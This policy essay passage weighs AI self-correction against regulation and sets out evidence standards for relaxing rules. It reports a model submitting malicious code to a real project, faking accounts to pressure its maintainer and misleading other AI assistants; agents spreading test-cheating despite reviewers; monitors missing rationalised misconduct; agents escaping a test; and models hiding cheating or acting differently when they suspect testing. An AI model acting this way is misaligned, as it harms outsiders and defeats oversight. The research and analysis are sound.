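The railroads offered automated inspection as a remedy for bad track, and Harrison.ai offered its software as a remedy for missed diagnoses. With the most advanced general-purpose models, the danger comes from the AI itself, and the dispute is over whether governments should regulate its developers. Some opponents of new rules claim that developers, their customers or other AI systems will deal with the faults without a regulator. Most of these rules do not exist yet, so deregulation here usually means deciding not to adopt them.

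### Three versions of the claim

One version of this claim is that models become safer as they become more capable. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards) than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented this as a product feature, not as an argument against regulation. But if every generation were safer than the last in all respects, a law written for today's models would soon be unnecessary.

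Another version of this claim is that defensive AI will keep harmful AI in check, so rules that slow development make people less safe. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has argued this for several years. Its *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* (2023) argues that criminals will always find ways to misuse tools, and that heavy requirements would "chill the development of the very AI tools that could combat misuse". Mozilla hopes that defenders can find software flaws before attackers do, which would support this view.

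The third version of the claim relies on competition and reputation. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) started an online debate in which Tabarrok argued that firms take better account of distant costs than governments do. A farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, because exhausted land would sell for less, but a politician about to leave office has no such stake. By the same logic, an AI company's value should fall today if investors expect its models to do expensive damage in ten years. Alan Greenspan trusted lenders' self-interest for similar reasons until the 2008 financial crisis. Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways", but doubts that governments would improve them.

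### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping.

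The attack caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The incident is therefore good evidence of what the model does when only its own judgment could prevent it from attacking, though not of how often customers would see such behavior.

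Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They began each run with a summary of the model's work up to just before it submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

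But the model usually gave the right answer when the researchers asked it directly. With only about four of the additions, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. This is a problem for the idea that a model clever enough to recognize harm will avoid causing it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". It cited weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated, such as a project file for AI coding tools, which many human programmers have. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task.

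### Are newer models safer?

The same researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
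| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. One likely reason is that GPT-5.5, when it stopped short of an attack, mostly cited practical obstacles, and a more skilled model can overcome more of those. GPT-6 Astra may be harder for users to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI says, and still be more likely to attack outsiders on its own initiative. (The 32 percent is hard to interpret, however, because in 89 percent of runs Astra's written reasoning stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.)

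Anthropic's later models are the best evidence for self-correction, and Anthropic needed no new law to improve them. They attacked far less than Mythos 5, and when they held back, it was mainly because they judged an attack harmful or out of scope. Opus 5.5 was the only one of seven models in the main replay experiment that never continued the original attack.

The difficulty is that the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. A simple calculation shows how much awareness could explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects such a test:

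observed attack rate = attack rate when unsuspecting × share of runs without suspicion

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2 percent of runs, so its rate when it did not suspect a test would be about 61 percent. A model with the same tendency would score 31 percent if it suspected a test in half of its runs, and would have to suspect one in about 98 percent of them to score as low as Opus 5. Awareness of testing can therefore explain the whole improvement only if Opus 5 suspected a test in nearly every run. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal every suspicion. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as a test of alignment in 45 percent of its answers.

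Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but by the rule of three, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, if companies gave such a model 100,000 similar tasks, it would make about 1,000 attacks.

### AI that checks other AI

Defensive AI has to do more than detect a fault. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. Correct code failed the faulty test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' work, and their behavior depended heavily on what was in it:

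| What the agent saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat, perhaps because a rejected cheat still shows how to get past the faulty test. Vaid concludes that rejection "offers little protection". That is a bit too strong, because 34 percent is far below 94 percent, though the figures come from separate experiments. But it is also far above 4 percent, so a company that relied on the reviewer alone would still have a serious problem.

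In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Agents also kept cheating on a new problem within the same conversation, but the cheating mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. These results suggest that a company can limit the spread of cheating by warning agents early and replacing those that have seen a cheat.

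The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is some independent support for the view that newer Claude models behave better. Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.

An AI monitor can also fail to detect a fault. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. If a monitor relies on the explanation given by the system it is checking, it can repeat that system's mistake.

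ICLE's argument about delay is stronger for some rules than for others. A rule that made every security company seek approval for a new AI tool would burden defenders, while many criminals would ignore it. But a rule that delayed the public release of a powerful model would also keep the model from criminals who could not steal it, and could still let defenders use it. Anthropic gave defenders this kind of head start with Mythos Preview.

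### When a company has a reason to fix a fault

OpenAI gave a clear example of a company correcting itself in September 2026, when it dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had expected to launch the model in October. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

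In an earlier case, OpenAI expanded its testing of GPT-6 Astra in August and paused some internal work because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The journalist Seetharaman reported that the company also paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform.

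These decisions are evidence that companies sometimes put safety before speed. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that lies and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The company could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. And OpenAI set its own standard for release, so a developer with a lower standard could have released a similar model.

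A company has a financial reason to fix a fault only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the company and makes the company pay. Suppose a fault will cause $100 million of harm and would cost $20 million to fix. There is a 50 percent chance that anyone notices the harm, a 40 percent chance that they then trace it to the company, and the company would then bear half the cost. Its expected loss is:

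$100 million × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = $10 million

A company that considered only its own costs would leave the fault alone, even though fixing it would save $80 million overall. Some kinds of harm pass this test and others do not:

| Harm | Noticed? | Traced to the developer? | Costly to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant gives a paying customer broken code | Usually | Yes | Yes, because customers leave |
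| An AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer | Not always | Only with good records | Only if the victim sues or the public finds out |
| Criminals commit fraud with a freely downloadable model | Often | Rarely | Very little |
| A disaster does more damage than the company is worth | Yes | Probably | Only up to the company's value |

The last row also limits Tabarrok's argument. A farmer who ruins the soil loses the value of the farm, but a company that causes a trillion-dollar disaster cannot lose more than it owns. Its share price therefore understates the risk to everyone else.

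### How much depended on outsiders

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to real organizations' systems during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity. A market can learn about faults from victims' complaints, but complaints would not have revealed these incidents.

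Anthropic itself found three cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found the missing records in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic's commitment to show its records to outsiders thus led it to find an incident that its first search had missed.

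Outsiders played a larger part in the Mythos 5 case. AISI designed the test, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI also compared models from two competing developers under the same conditions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in an earlier set of AISI tests, all five models cheated on hacking tasks and most would not admit it when asked. Questioning a model therefore cannot replace checking what it did.

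The outside testers also depended on the developers. AISI needed access to the models' full written reasoning and to versions without some of their safeguards, and Anthropic shared its own findings. Outside testing can also cause accidents. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built and that a configuration error had left open to the internet.

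The record supports a modest version of the self-correction claim, that developers fix serious faults, often quickly, when someone finds them. It does not show that they would find as many faults without outside testers, or that a company less interested in safety would invite those testers in.

### The case for waiting

ICLE's best argument does not depend on AI correcting itself. The think tank recommends "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while regulators gather evidence. It argues that waiting has option value because a regulator can still adopt a rule later, when it knows more about what the rule should cover, whereas a premature rule can impose costs that nobody can recover. ICLE also cites research on telecommunications rules that delayed digital networks and mobile phones.

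An invented example shows when waiting pays. Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year. There is a 20 percent chance that the risk is serious, in which case the harm without the rule is $8 billion a year, and the rule would prevent all of it. After two years, everyone will know whether the risk is serious. Regulating now costs $4 billion over those two years, while waiting has an expected cost of 20 percent of $16 billion, or $3.2 billion. Two further assumptions can change the result:

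| Assumptions | Regulate now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can repeal the rule after two years, and no disaster is possible | $4.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Same, but a serious risk brings a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster while waiting | $4.0 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Same risk of disaster, but an unnecessary rule would remain for eight more years | $16.8 billion | $5.2 billion |

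Supporters of early regulation emphasize the second row because some disasters cannot be undone, while ICLE emphasizes the third because bad rules can last a long time. But ICLE also recommends that AI regulations include expiry dates and compulsory reviews, which would move a rule from the third row toward the second and make it much less risky to adopt early.

Delaying regulation helps lawmakers write better rules later only if someone collects information in the meantime. This supports early rules on incident reporting and outside testing, since they produce the evidence that later rules need. ICLE presents holding off on regulation as a way to learn, and uses the commercial spaceflight law as its model. That law made an exception for serious incidents, so anyone who wants to follow it for AI should say in advance what kind of incident would end the delay.

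Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, replies to people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but oppose each proposed bill. These critics, the law professors and policy writers Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, objected that state bills in California and New York were vague, hard for states to enforce and likely to produce conflicting rules. Salib, who is skeptical of AI regulation in general, answers that the first two complaints apply to almost any law. The bills covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training, and let each developer choose its own precautions. Because he expected no federal safety law soon, he argued that rejecting the state bills in the hope of a better one would mean having no law at all. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since become law, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*,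 which compares them with a federal draft.

The harm caused by delay is also the main issue for people who worry about human extinction. In the debate that Tabarrok started, Matthew Barnett pointed out that about 0.7 percent of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent most deaths, a one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, accepted that threshold for people who prioritize those alive today, but thought a pause at the right moment would reduce the risk by at least ten percentage points. They disagree mostly about how dangerous the technology is and whether a pause would help, and neither could settle this with evidence about today's models.

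### The bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would leave to developers:

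| Proposal | Sponsors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

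The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with harm to strangers, because it would make developers pay for damage even when they lose no customers over it. It would do less about a disaster whose damages exceed the developer's assets. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is better suited to that danger because it applies before harm occurs, but it would also delay models that turn out to be safe.

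Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, according to Representative Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). FAI explains that this version would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the many AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

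Developers are also trying to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. If he is right, even a company that promotes itself as safety-minded may prefer rules that leave the final decision about release to developers.

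The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

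## The evidence to demand before a rule is relaxed

In most of these disputes, the regulator had to decide before anyone had collected the evidence needed to settle them. Banks could not say how much laundering they missed, and the railroads did not have to keep comparable lines under full inspection. A regulator can avoid much of this by agreeing with the applicant, before a trial starts, on what they will measure and what result is good enough. The procedure below has eight steps. A request to drop a duplicate form might need only the first two, but a proposal to remove a pilot needs all eight.

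### 1. State the rule's purpose and the exact relaxation sought

The applicant should name the rule, the harm it guards against, and who would be exempt from which requirements, where and for how long. Otherwise a company can use evidence about one danger to avoid a rule about another. For example, a low crash rate does not justify dropping a standard against car theft.

A precise request also keeps regulators from relaxing a rule further than the evidence supports. Banks gave fraud detection as their main example of AI they needed quickly, but US regulators left all generative AI, including agents that might approve loans, out of their guidance on models.

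Officials should also state their other reasons for relaxing a rule. The White House budget office withdrew its software attestation requirement because it considered the process burdensome and unproven, so nobody should later cite the withdrawal as a finding about AI.

### 2. Choose the comparison

In the four-way comparison, the right baseline depends on whether the operator would use the AI even if the rule stayed. The two sides should settle this before they see any results, because afterward each will prefer the baseline that helps its case.

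Regulators also have to decide how high to set the baseline. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones. In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules that require a driverless car to do at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). That standard is stricter, but no public record gives the crash rate of competent drivers, so regulators would have to rely on simulations and track tests.

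Sometimes nobody has checked the baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often compare AI with people or older systems that never had formal certification. Showing that AI is no worse than an old money-laundering detector means little if the old detector missed most of the laundering.

### 3. Measure the harm, or justify the proxy

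The best evidence is a count of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If that harm is too rare to count usefully, the applicant can use a proxy, but should first show that the proxy covers the faults the rule catches and that past changes in the proxy went along with changes in the harm.

An invented example of automated track inspection shows how a safety proxy can improve while total accidents rise. A railroad has 100 derailments, 30 from bad track geometry and 70 from other track faults. New machines halve the geometry derailments to 15. Because people now inspect less often, the other derailments rise by a quarter, to 87.5. Geometry derailments, the proxy, have fallen by 50 percent, but total derailments have risen from 100 to 102.5.

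A good proxy for safety is hard to improve without improving safety itself. A bank's count of false alerts doesn't meet this standard, because the bank can lower it just by raising the threshold for an alert.

### 4. Obtain data the applicant does not control

Like the German banks that underestimated default risk, an applicant for a lighter rule has an incentive to understate risk. It may not need to lie, since it can choose which results to publish.

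The railroads' waiver includes a useful safeguard, because FRA can check the railroad's results by running its own measuring vehicles over the same lines. FRA can also pause the waiver if its inspectors' reports differ significantly from those of the railroad's inspectors. Insurance claims provided a similar check on Waymo's figures.

A regulator can check a company's accident reports against a small number of accidents it learns of from hospitals or the police. If the company leaves one accident in five out of its reports, checking just 14 accidents gives the regulator a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The same check is much less likely to catch a company that hides one accident in 100, but an omission that small would also distort the results much less.

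### 5. Test whether the result is good enough

People often look for a statistically significant difference, fail to find one, and conclude that relaxing the rule is safe. The following example shows the mistake. Two groups of operators drive the same number of miles with the same AI. The group under the rule has 100 accidents, and the group without it has 110. The ratio is 1.10, and if accidents are independent, its 95 percent confidence interval is approximately:

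ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two accident counts. The square root is 0.138, which makes the exponential 1.31. Dividing and multiplying 1.10 by 1.31 gives an interval of 0.84 to 1.44. The interval includes 1, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a 44 percent increase in accidents, which few regulators would accept.

A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out an increase larger than a margin fixed beforehand. Drug regulators use it to compare a new treatment with an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies it to safety as well as effectiveness. The new arrangement passes only if its entire 95 percent interval is on the acceptable side of the margin. With a margin of 1.2, the relaxation in the example fails because its interval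 extends to 1.44. The trial was too small to show that dropping the rule is acceptable, but this does not show that dropping it is dangerous.

Significance and non-inferiority can give any combination of answers:

| Accidents with the rule | Accidents without it | Ratio | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Passes a margin of 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1.10 | 0.84–1.44 | No | No |
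| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.60–1.07 | No | Yes |
| 250 | 250 | 1.00 | 0.84–1.19 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | 1.10 | 1.04–1.17 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, dropping the rule almost certainly causes more accidents, yet it passes because the increase is below 20 percent. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) illustrates the same possibility with drugs. "Non-inferior" therefore does not mean "at least as safe". A regulator whose legal test is an equivalent level of safety would struggle to justify a margin of 1.2.

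Setting a margin means deciding how many extra accidents are acceptable. One way to decide is to compare the harm they would do with the money saved by relaxing the rule. If a rule costs $30 million a year, and 100 accidents a year happen under it that do $1.5 million of harm each, the savings would equal the harm from 20 extra accidents. The break-even margin is then 1.2 times the current number of accidents. If each accident does $3 million of harm, it falls to 1.1.

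The FDA's guidance on drugs suggests an upper limit for the margin, which can never exceed the whole benefit of the existing treatment and is usually smaller. The guidance does not cover drug safety trials, but the same reasoning applies to rules. If a rule reduces accidents from 9 to 6, removing it multiplies them by 1.5, so a regulator who accepted a margin of 1.5 could lose the rule's entire benefit.

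Applicants will want a margin that their trial can meet, but the European Medicines Agency does not accept this as a reason for choosing one. It says that if no feasible trial can exclude a meaningful loss, the applicant should admit that it cannot show what the regulator asked for. The agency also strongly discourages changing the margin after the results are in.

The margin should be set both as a number of accidents and as a ratio. Suppose a regulator expects 10 accidents per million trips and allows two more. If the rate under the rule is actually four, two more would be an increase of 50 percent, not 20. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* found that recalculating margins from the actual event rates changed the outcome of one trial in four, and it suggests using both kinds of margin.

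**How many accidents the test needs.** If the two groups have equal numbers of accidents, each needs about 230 to pass a margin of 1.2. But groups with the same underlying risk rarely have exactly the same count. With about 230 expected in each group, a relaxation that did no harm would pass only half the time. These are the numbers that would give it an 80 percent chance:

| Margin | Accidents needed in each group |
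|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 1,730 |
| 1.2 | About 470 |
| 1.3 | About 230 |
| 1.5 | About 95 |
| 1.8 | About 45 |

A careless trial usually makes it harder to show that one treatment is better than another, but it can make it easier to show that one is not meaningfully worse (non-inferiority). The European Medicines Agency warns that a poor trial makes treatments look more alike than they are. If dropping an inspection raises accidents by 30 percent, but half of the operators in the trial keep inspecting as before, the measured increase will be only 15 percent, and the change could wrongly pass. This is why FRA warned about data from railroads that keep inspecting.

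A trial can also mislead if operators in the control group ignore the rule. Both groups may then have the same accident rate because neither is following it. The regulator needs to check whether each group followed the rule as well as how many accidents it had.

### 6. Check for rare, severe and system-wide failures

Airliners would never have enough accidents for this test. Regulators of industries with so few accidents have long used safety cases instead. Britain introduced them for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case breaks a claim that nobody can test directly into smaller, testable claims. As Lee and colleagues describe it, each claim needs evidence and an argument that connects the two.

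A simplified safety case for letting one pilot sleep might look like this:

- **Claim:** The sudden illness of the pilot on duty will cause a crash on no more than one flight in 100 million.
- **Argument:** Such a crash requires the pilot to fall ill, the alarm to fail to wake the colleague, and the aircraft to be unable to fly safely by itself.
- **Evidence:** Medical records put the chance of illness at one in 10,000 flights. Tests show that the alarm and the automatic flight system each fail no more than once in 100 such emergencies.

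Multiplying the three chances gives one in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming that figure directly would take 300 million flights without such a crash, but each of the two systems needs only 300 tests without a failure.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If an electrical fault can disable both the alarm and the automatic flight system, the flight system might fail in one in ten of the cases where the alarm has failed. The risk would then be one in 10 million flights, ten times the claimed figure. Testing the two systems separately would not reveal this, so they also have to be checked for shared causes of failure and tested together.

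A well-known weakness of safety cases is that they can merely approve a decision someone has already made, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety." They also object to arguing that a system is safe because pre-release tests found nothing wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of choices they made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument.

The new United Nations rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They also require audits and an in-car data recorder. A January 2026 draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would not have required advance approval of safety cases. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the draft described the skills a car must have in words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", which manufacturers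 and regulators could interpret differently.

A safety case is less likely to be a formality if the regulator attaches a number to each important claim, has an outsider look for ways the argument could be wrong, and states which results would refute it. The case must also say which version of the AI it covers because, as Lee and colleagues warn, a supplier can change a model without the consent of the company that uses it.

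An applicant can also build up experience in stages. Suppose a service completes three million trips without a fatal accident. By the rule of three, its fatal accident rate could still be as high as one per million trips. If the regulator will accept one expected fatal accident at that rate, the next stage can be one million trips. In general, each stage can have a third as many trips as all the earlier stages combined. If the regulator will accept three expected fatal accidents, each stage can double the total.

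A regulator can learn little from an average about whether many systems will fail at once, as some of Waymo's cars did in a blackout. It can test for this by giving every system the same problem at the same time. It could simulate a power cut across an entire city, or ask all banks how they would respond to the same market crash and add up the assets they would sell. It should do this even when each company has passed its own non-inferiority test.

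### 7. Relax in stages, with a control group, a reversion trigger and an expiry date

The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has run the kind of experiment that FRA did not require of the railroads. The "uptick rule" restricted short selling when a stock's price was falling. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. The SEC ranked the stocks in a large index by trading volume and suspended such restrictions for every third one, which gave it about 1,000 exempt stocks and a comparable group that still had the restrictions.

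The SEC wrote in *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006) that the pilot's results generally favored removing the restrictions. It voted to repeal the rule in June 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), the pilot had found no significant harm, but people soon worried that the repeal had made markets more volatile. In 2008, executives of large financial firms blamed short sellers for their firms' falling share prices. The executives had an incentive to blame someone else, so their complaints don't show that the repeal was a mistake.

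The pilot still had two limits that apply to trials of AI. It took place before the crisis, so it could not show how the market would behave in one. It also exempted only a third of the stocks, so it could not show what would happen when all of them were exempt. After the repeal, short selling increased even in stocks that had already been exempt, possibly because traders could now use strategies that involved selling many stocks at once. A trial with a few hundred driverless cars could similarly miss problems that appear only when most cars are driverless.

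The SEC later brought back a restriction on short selling that applies only after a circuit breaker trips. This is a sensible compromise because it leaves short selling unrestricted in ordinary conditions and restores protection when the evidence from calm years no longer applies. A trigger for reinstating a relaxed AI rule could likewise respond to unusual conditions as well as to bad results.

The applicant also has to be able to return to the old rule if a trigger is met. A railroad that has dismissed half of its inspectors cannot quickly resume twice-weekly inspections. The applicant should therefore keep enough trained staff and equipment to follow the old rule until the trial ends.

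An expiry date is meant to make someone look at the results, but it can be left out or pass without a decision. FRA's letter mentions a track inspection waiver for the Long Island Rail Road, dating from the 1970s, that has no expiry date, so the railroad never has to justify it again. Similar waivers for two other commuter railroads expired in 2022, and three years later FRA still hadn't answered their requests for renewal. An expiry date should therefore come with a deadline for the regulator to decide.

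Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, can provide several of these protections. Under the European Union's AI Act, authorities can suspend a test if they cannot reduce its risks, participants remain liable for harm to others, and an exit report records the results. But sandboxes don't automatically include a control group. Waivers under Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act could last ten years, which would produce plenty of experience but might not show what the waived rule would have prevented.

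### 8. Keep the reporting duties that show whether it worked

Without reports, the regulator can't tell when a trigger has been met or judge a renewal, though a company may consider reporting a burden to remove. Reports should cover accidents, exposure (such as miles driven) and any changes to the AI. Operators still under the rule should report the same things. Small gaps matter too, such as the months in which NHTSA did not ask for the zip code of each crash.

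The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would have improved reporting by requiring makers of driverless cars to report their mileage every quarter for at least five years. But the draft's national database would have replaced NHTSA's existing reporting order and covered only serious crashes. Minor crashes matter because they are common enough to reveal a problem before somebody is badly hurt.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

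Applying the whole procedure to every request would waste time. The demand should rise with the harm that a mistake could do and with the difficulty of undoing it:

| Relaxation | If it turns out to be a mistake | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop collecting a duplicate form | Little harm, and easy to restore | An explanation of why the form adds nothing |
| Inspect some railway lines less often for a year | More defects, but inspections can resume | A good reason to expect no harm, and a trial with a control group |
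| Allow unlimited sales of a new driverless car | Many injuries, and the cars are already on the road | A passed test on injuries, and checks for system-wide failures |
| Fly all airliners with one pilot | Hundreds of deaths in one accident, and too few trained pilots to reverse quickly | A full safety case, tests of components and years of staged use |

Relaxing a rule can be easy to reverse legally but hard to reverse in practice. A regulator can cancel a waiver that allows cars without brake pedals, but a carmaker that has already sold 90,000 of these cars cannot easily add the pedals.

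A regulator can ask for evidence in stages, as the FDA did with diabetes drugs. In 2008 it began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show that they did not cause too many heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* explains that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run another trial after the drug went on sale. Ruling out a risk ratio of 1.8 takes about a fifth as many events as ruling out 1.3, so patients could get a promising drug sooner while the company collected the rest of the evidence. A change-control plan for medical AI is similar in that the company and the FDA agree on later tests in advance.

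### Counting the cost of delay

A demanding procedure favors existing rules, including bad ones. If each half of a trial on the railways had 40 derailments a year, collecting 470 in each would take almost 12 years, more than twice the length of the current waiver. If the railroads are right, they would spend those years paying for useless inspections. If a rule keeps out an AI that prevents deaths, people would die while the regulator waited for better statistics. A small company may also give up on a trial that a large one might be able to afford.

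If regulators wait for nearly perfect driverless cars, hundreds of thousands more people could die over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. This is a powerful argument against demanding near perfection, but not against checking that the cars are at least safer than human drivers.

A regulator can compare the costs of waiting and of acting too soon. In this invented example, relaxing a rule everywhere would save 20 lives a year if the applicant is right and cost 40 if the applicant is wrong. A two-year trial on a tenth of the industry would reveal the truth, and so would two years of relaxing the rule everywhere. The table shows the average number of lives saved over ten years, compared with keeping the rule:

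| Policy | Applicant 60% likely to be right | Applicant 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Relax it everywhere for good | −40 | 80 |
| Relax it everywhere, and restore it after two years if it does harm | 88 | 144 |
| Run the trial, then decide | 95 | 130 |

Keeping the rule forever is much worse than running the trial, so critics of overcautious regulators have a strong case. At 80 percent, even the trial is too cautious. It is better to relax the rule everywhere at once, as long as the regulator can restore it. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance that the applicant is right, because the expected gain during the first two years is then zero:

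chance of being right × 20 = chance of being wrong × 40

The example favors immediate relaxation by assuming that the regulator will know after two years whether the change did harm. A regulator that relaxes a rule everywhere has no control group, so it may be unable to tell. If it never found out, relaxing the rule everywhere would save an average of 80 lives at 80 percent, compared with 130 for the trial.

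To apply the method, the applicant should estimate the benefit of each month of earlier approval, and the regulator should estimate the harm from a mistake. Both should publish their assumptions and count only the delay that the demand for evidence adds. If relaxing the rule would save money instead of lives, the same calculation works once both sides put a monetary value on the accidents.

Companies can also get an answer faster by pooling their trials, as hospitals do through shared registries. The regulator can save time by testing for injuries before it has enough data on deaths, or by starting with a looser margin in a small area. When it refuses a request, it should say what evidence would change its mind.

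### Who should bear the burden of proof

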